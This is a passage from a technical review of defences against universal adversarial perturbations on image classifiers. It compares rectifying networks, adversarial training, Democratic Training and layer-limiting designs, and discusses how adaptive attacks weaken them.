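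Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, describe the same problem in defences against perturbations made separately for each image. Their defence network E estimates the perturbation in an image x and subtracts it:

cleaned image = x − E(x).

Training adjusts E until the classifier labels the cleaned images correctly. If all the training perturbations come from one model, the defence is much weaker against attacks computed on a different one. Liu, Xie and colleagues therefore use several models and tend to switch between those whose outputs differ most. With ResNet-34 as the protected model, their average defence rate exceeded 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet.

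A defender could try the same approach with universal perturbations, since the model's owner has its weights and can compute perturbations at every level of attacker knowledge. Wider training would still not settle what happens when an attacker studies the defence itself. The 2017 paper addresses this by keeping the rectifying network and the detector secret, so it relies on secrecy about the defence rather than about the training data.

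### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. The defender adds perturbations to some of the training images, keeps their correct labels and continues training. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* tests this method against class-impression attacks, using an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. After two passes through the data, the attack's fooling rate had fallen from 75.28% to 62.51%.

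Mopuri, Uppala and Babu then retrained their perturbation generator on the hardened model, and the rate rose to 68.72%. This reversed about half of the drop that hardening had caused, without using any real images. Several more rounds of hardening and retraining didn't make the model significantly more robust. Two passes are very little training, though, so stronger versions of this defense might still work.

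*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) compared several stronger versions with other defences. The attacks were targeted, so an attack succeeded only if it moved an image into a class chosen in advance. The figures are averages over six or seven networks.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
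| None | 12.6% | 79.4% | – |
| Adversarial training, untargeted | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 |
| Adversarial training, target class known | 46.4% | 16.7% | −10.4 |
| Training on ten known universal perturbations | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0.0 |
| TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 |
| DensePure, which repeatedly denoises the image | 80.2% | 1.0% | −12.1 |
| Clipping large features | 15.0% | 55.9% | −7.3 |
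| Democratic Training | 69.3% | 2.8% | −2 |

TRADES and DensePure gave the highest accuracy under attack, but each lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 12 points. Democratic Training, the paper's own method, was less accurate under attack but left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

It relies on a measure of how evenly a layer's response is spread over its units. The method turns the layer's activations into shares pₖ that add up to one, then computes their entropy:

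H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Four equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17 because one unit dominates. Sun, Sun and Zhao found that targeted universal perturbations lower the entropy in deep layers, bringing it close to the entropy for the perturbation alone. This agrees with the earlier finding that the perturbation dominates the network's response.

The defender takes a small set of clean images, at most 5% of the training set, and alters each one to lower its entropy. The defender then trains the model to label both the altered and the clean images correctly. Because this defence doesn't compute universal perturbations, it should be less tied to one attack than a rectifying network is. It kept the average success rate of four other targeted attacks below 3%.

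The defense was less effective against untargeted attacks. The fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0% on average, but it was still 55.9% on VGG-19 and 40.8% on GoogLeNet. On VGG-19, the untargeted perturbation didn't produce a clear drop in entropy, which may explain the weaker protection there.

### Limiting how changes grow between layers

A defender can also try to limit how much a perturbation grows as it passes through the network by using layers whose outputs never change more than their inputs do.

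The hybrid network that Mopuri and colleagues attacked begins with fixed filters, called a scattering transform, that have this property. The remaining layers are ordinary learned ones, so changes can still grow there. Averaged over the three levels of knowledge, the fooling rate was 31% on the hybrid, compared with 44% when VGG-13 and ResNet-18 served as each other's targets.

The test conditions favoured the hybrid. Mopuri and colleagues ran only transfer attacks, because gradients through the scattering transform are hard to compute, and the hybrid's first layers differ greatly from those of the surrogates. Its lower fooling rate may therefore reflect poor transfer rather than much greater robustness. A white-box attack would distinguish between these explanations.

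Clipping unusually large features barely helped in the comparison by Sun, Sun and Zhao, although it seems a more direct defense against over-firing. Its designers meant it for adversarial patches, which cover a small part of an image and tend to produce very large features. The comparison didn't include an over-firing attack, against which clipping might do better.

### Recent tests and attackers who adapt

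An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that such attacks can substantially bypass existing patch defences. SAC was easy to bypass, though PAD stayed robust. Defences that use randomness held up relatively well, because the randomness makes the attack harder to optimise.

Two papers from 2025 tested defences against perturbations made without training images, but neither attack adapted to the defence. Yan and Tian's attack used pixel statistics. Its average fooling rate on five networks fell from 81% to 58% under JPEG at quality 75, 53% under bilateral smoothing and 51% under Gaussian smoothing. Bilateral smoothing had left GD-UAP with 21.5% on GoogLeNet, and it left the newer attack with 26.7% there but 70.5% on VGG-16. (The paper's comparison with GD-UAP under JPEG is unreliable, because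 the rates it lists for quality 75 match those that Mopuri and colleagues published for quality 50.)

Lee and colleagues computed PSP-UAP on an undefended ResNet-152. JPEG compression lowered its fooling rate on that network from 85.7% to 58.6%, but on AlexNet only from 58.8% to 56.7%. On two models hardened with adversarial examples from several other networks, the perturbation changed 19.8% of labels on one and 13.1% on the other. Those were transfer attacks, so the low rates reflect both the hardening and the attacker's lack of access to the models' weights.

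An attacker who knows about the smoothing could include it in the optimisation by maximising the activations for a smoothed version of the noise plus the perturbation. That would favour patterns coarse enough to survive smoothing. Keeping the training data secret wouldn't prevent this attack, because it requires no training images.

Sun, Sun and Zhao tested Democratic Training against an adaptive attacker, though one with clean images, by computing new perturbations directly on six repaired networks. The average success rate was 23.6%, compared with 2.6% for perturbations computed before the repair, and it reached 40.9% on one network. Accuracy under attack fell from 66.5% to 48.6%. They describe the defence as robust to adaptive attacks. It clearly still helps, but the results for the earlier perturbations overstate its strength against an attacker who has the repaired weights.

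A second test used an attack that also kept the entropy high. On the original ResNet-50, this attack could match the entropy of clean images and still succeed 75.9% of the time, so low entropy is evidently not essential to an attack. These perturbations almost never worked on the repaired network, but they seem to have been computed on the original one. A harder test would be to compute them on the repaired network while still controlling the entropy.

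Other recent results don't settle how well defences withstand no-data attacks. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) presents a defence for encoders, networks that turn images into features for other models to use. In one setting with CIFAR-10, the defence raised average accuracy under attack from 22.4% to 78.3%. The five attacks tested include the 2016 algorithm but not GD-UAP or its successors. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) reports a universal attack that remained effective after blurring, dropped frames and the removal of small weights from the model, though the blur was mild (a standard deviation of at most 1).

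Secrecy can also hinder defenders. Sun, Sun and Zhao designed their repair method for people who use models trained by someone else, and it needs some clean images. If the model's maker keeps all the training data private, those users have to collect suitable images themselves.
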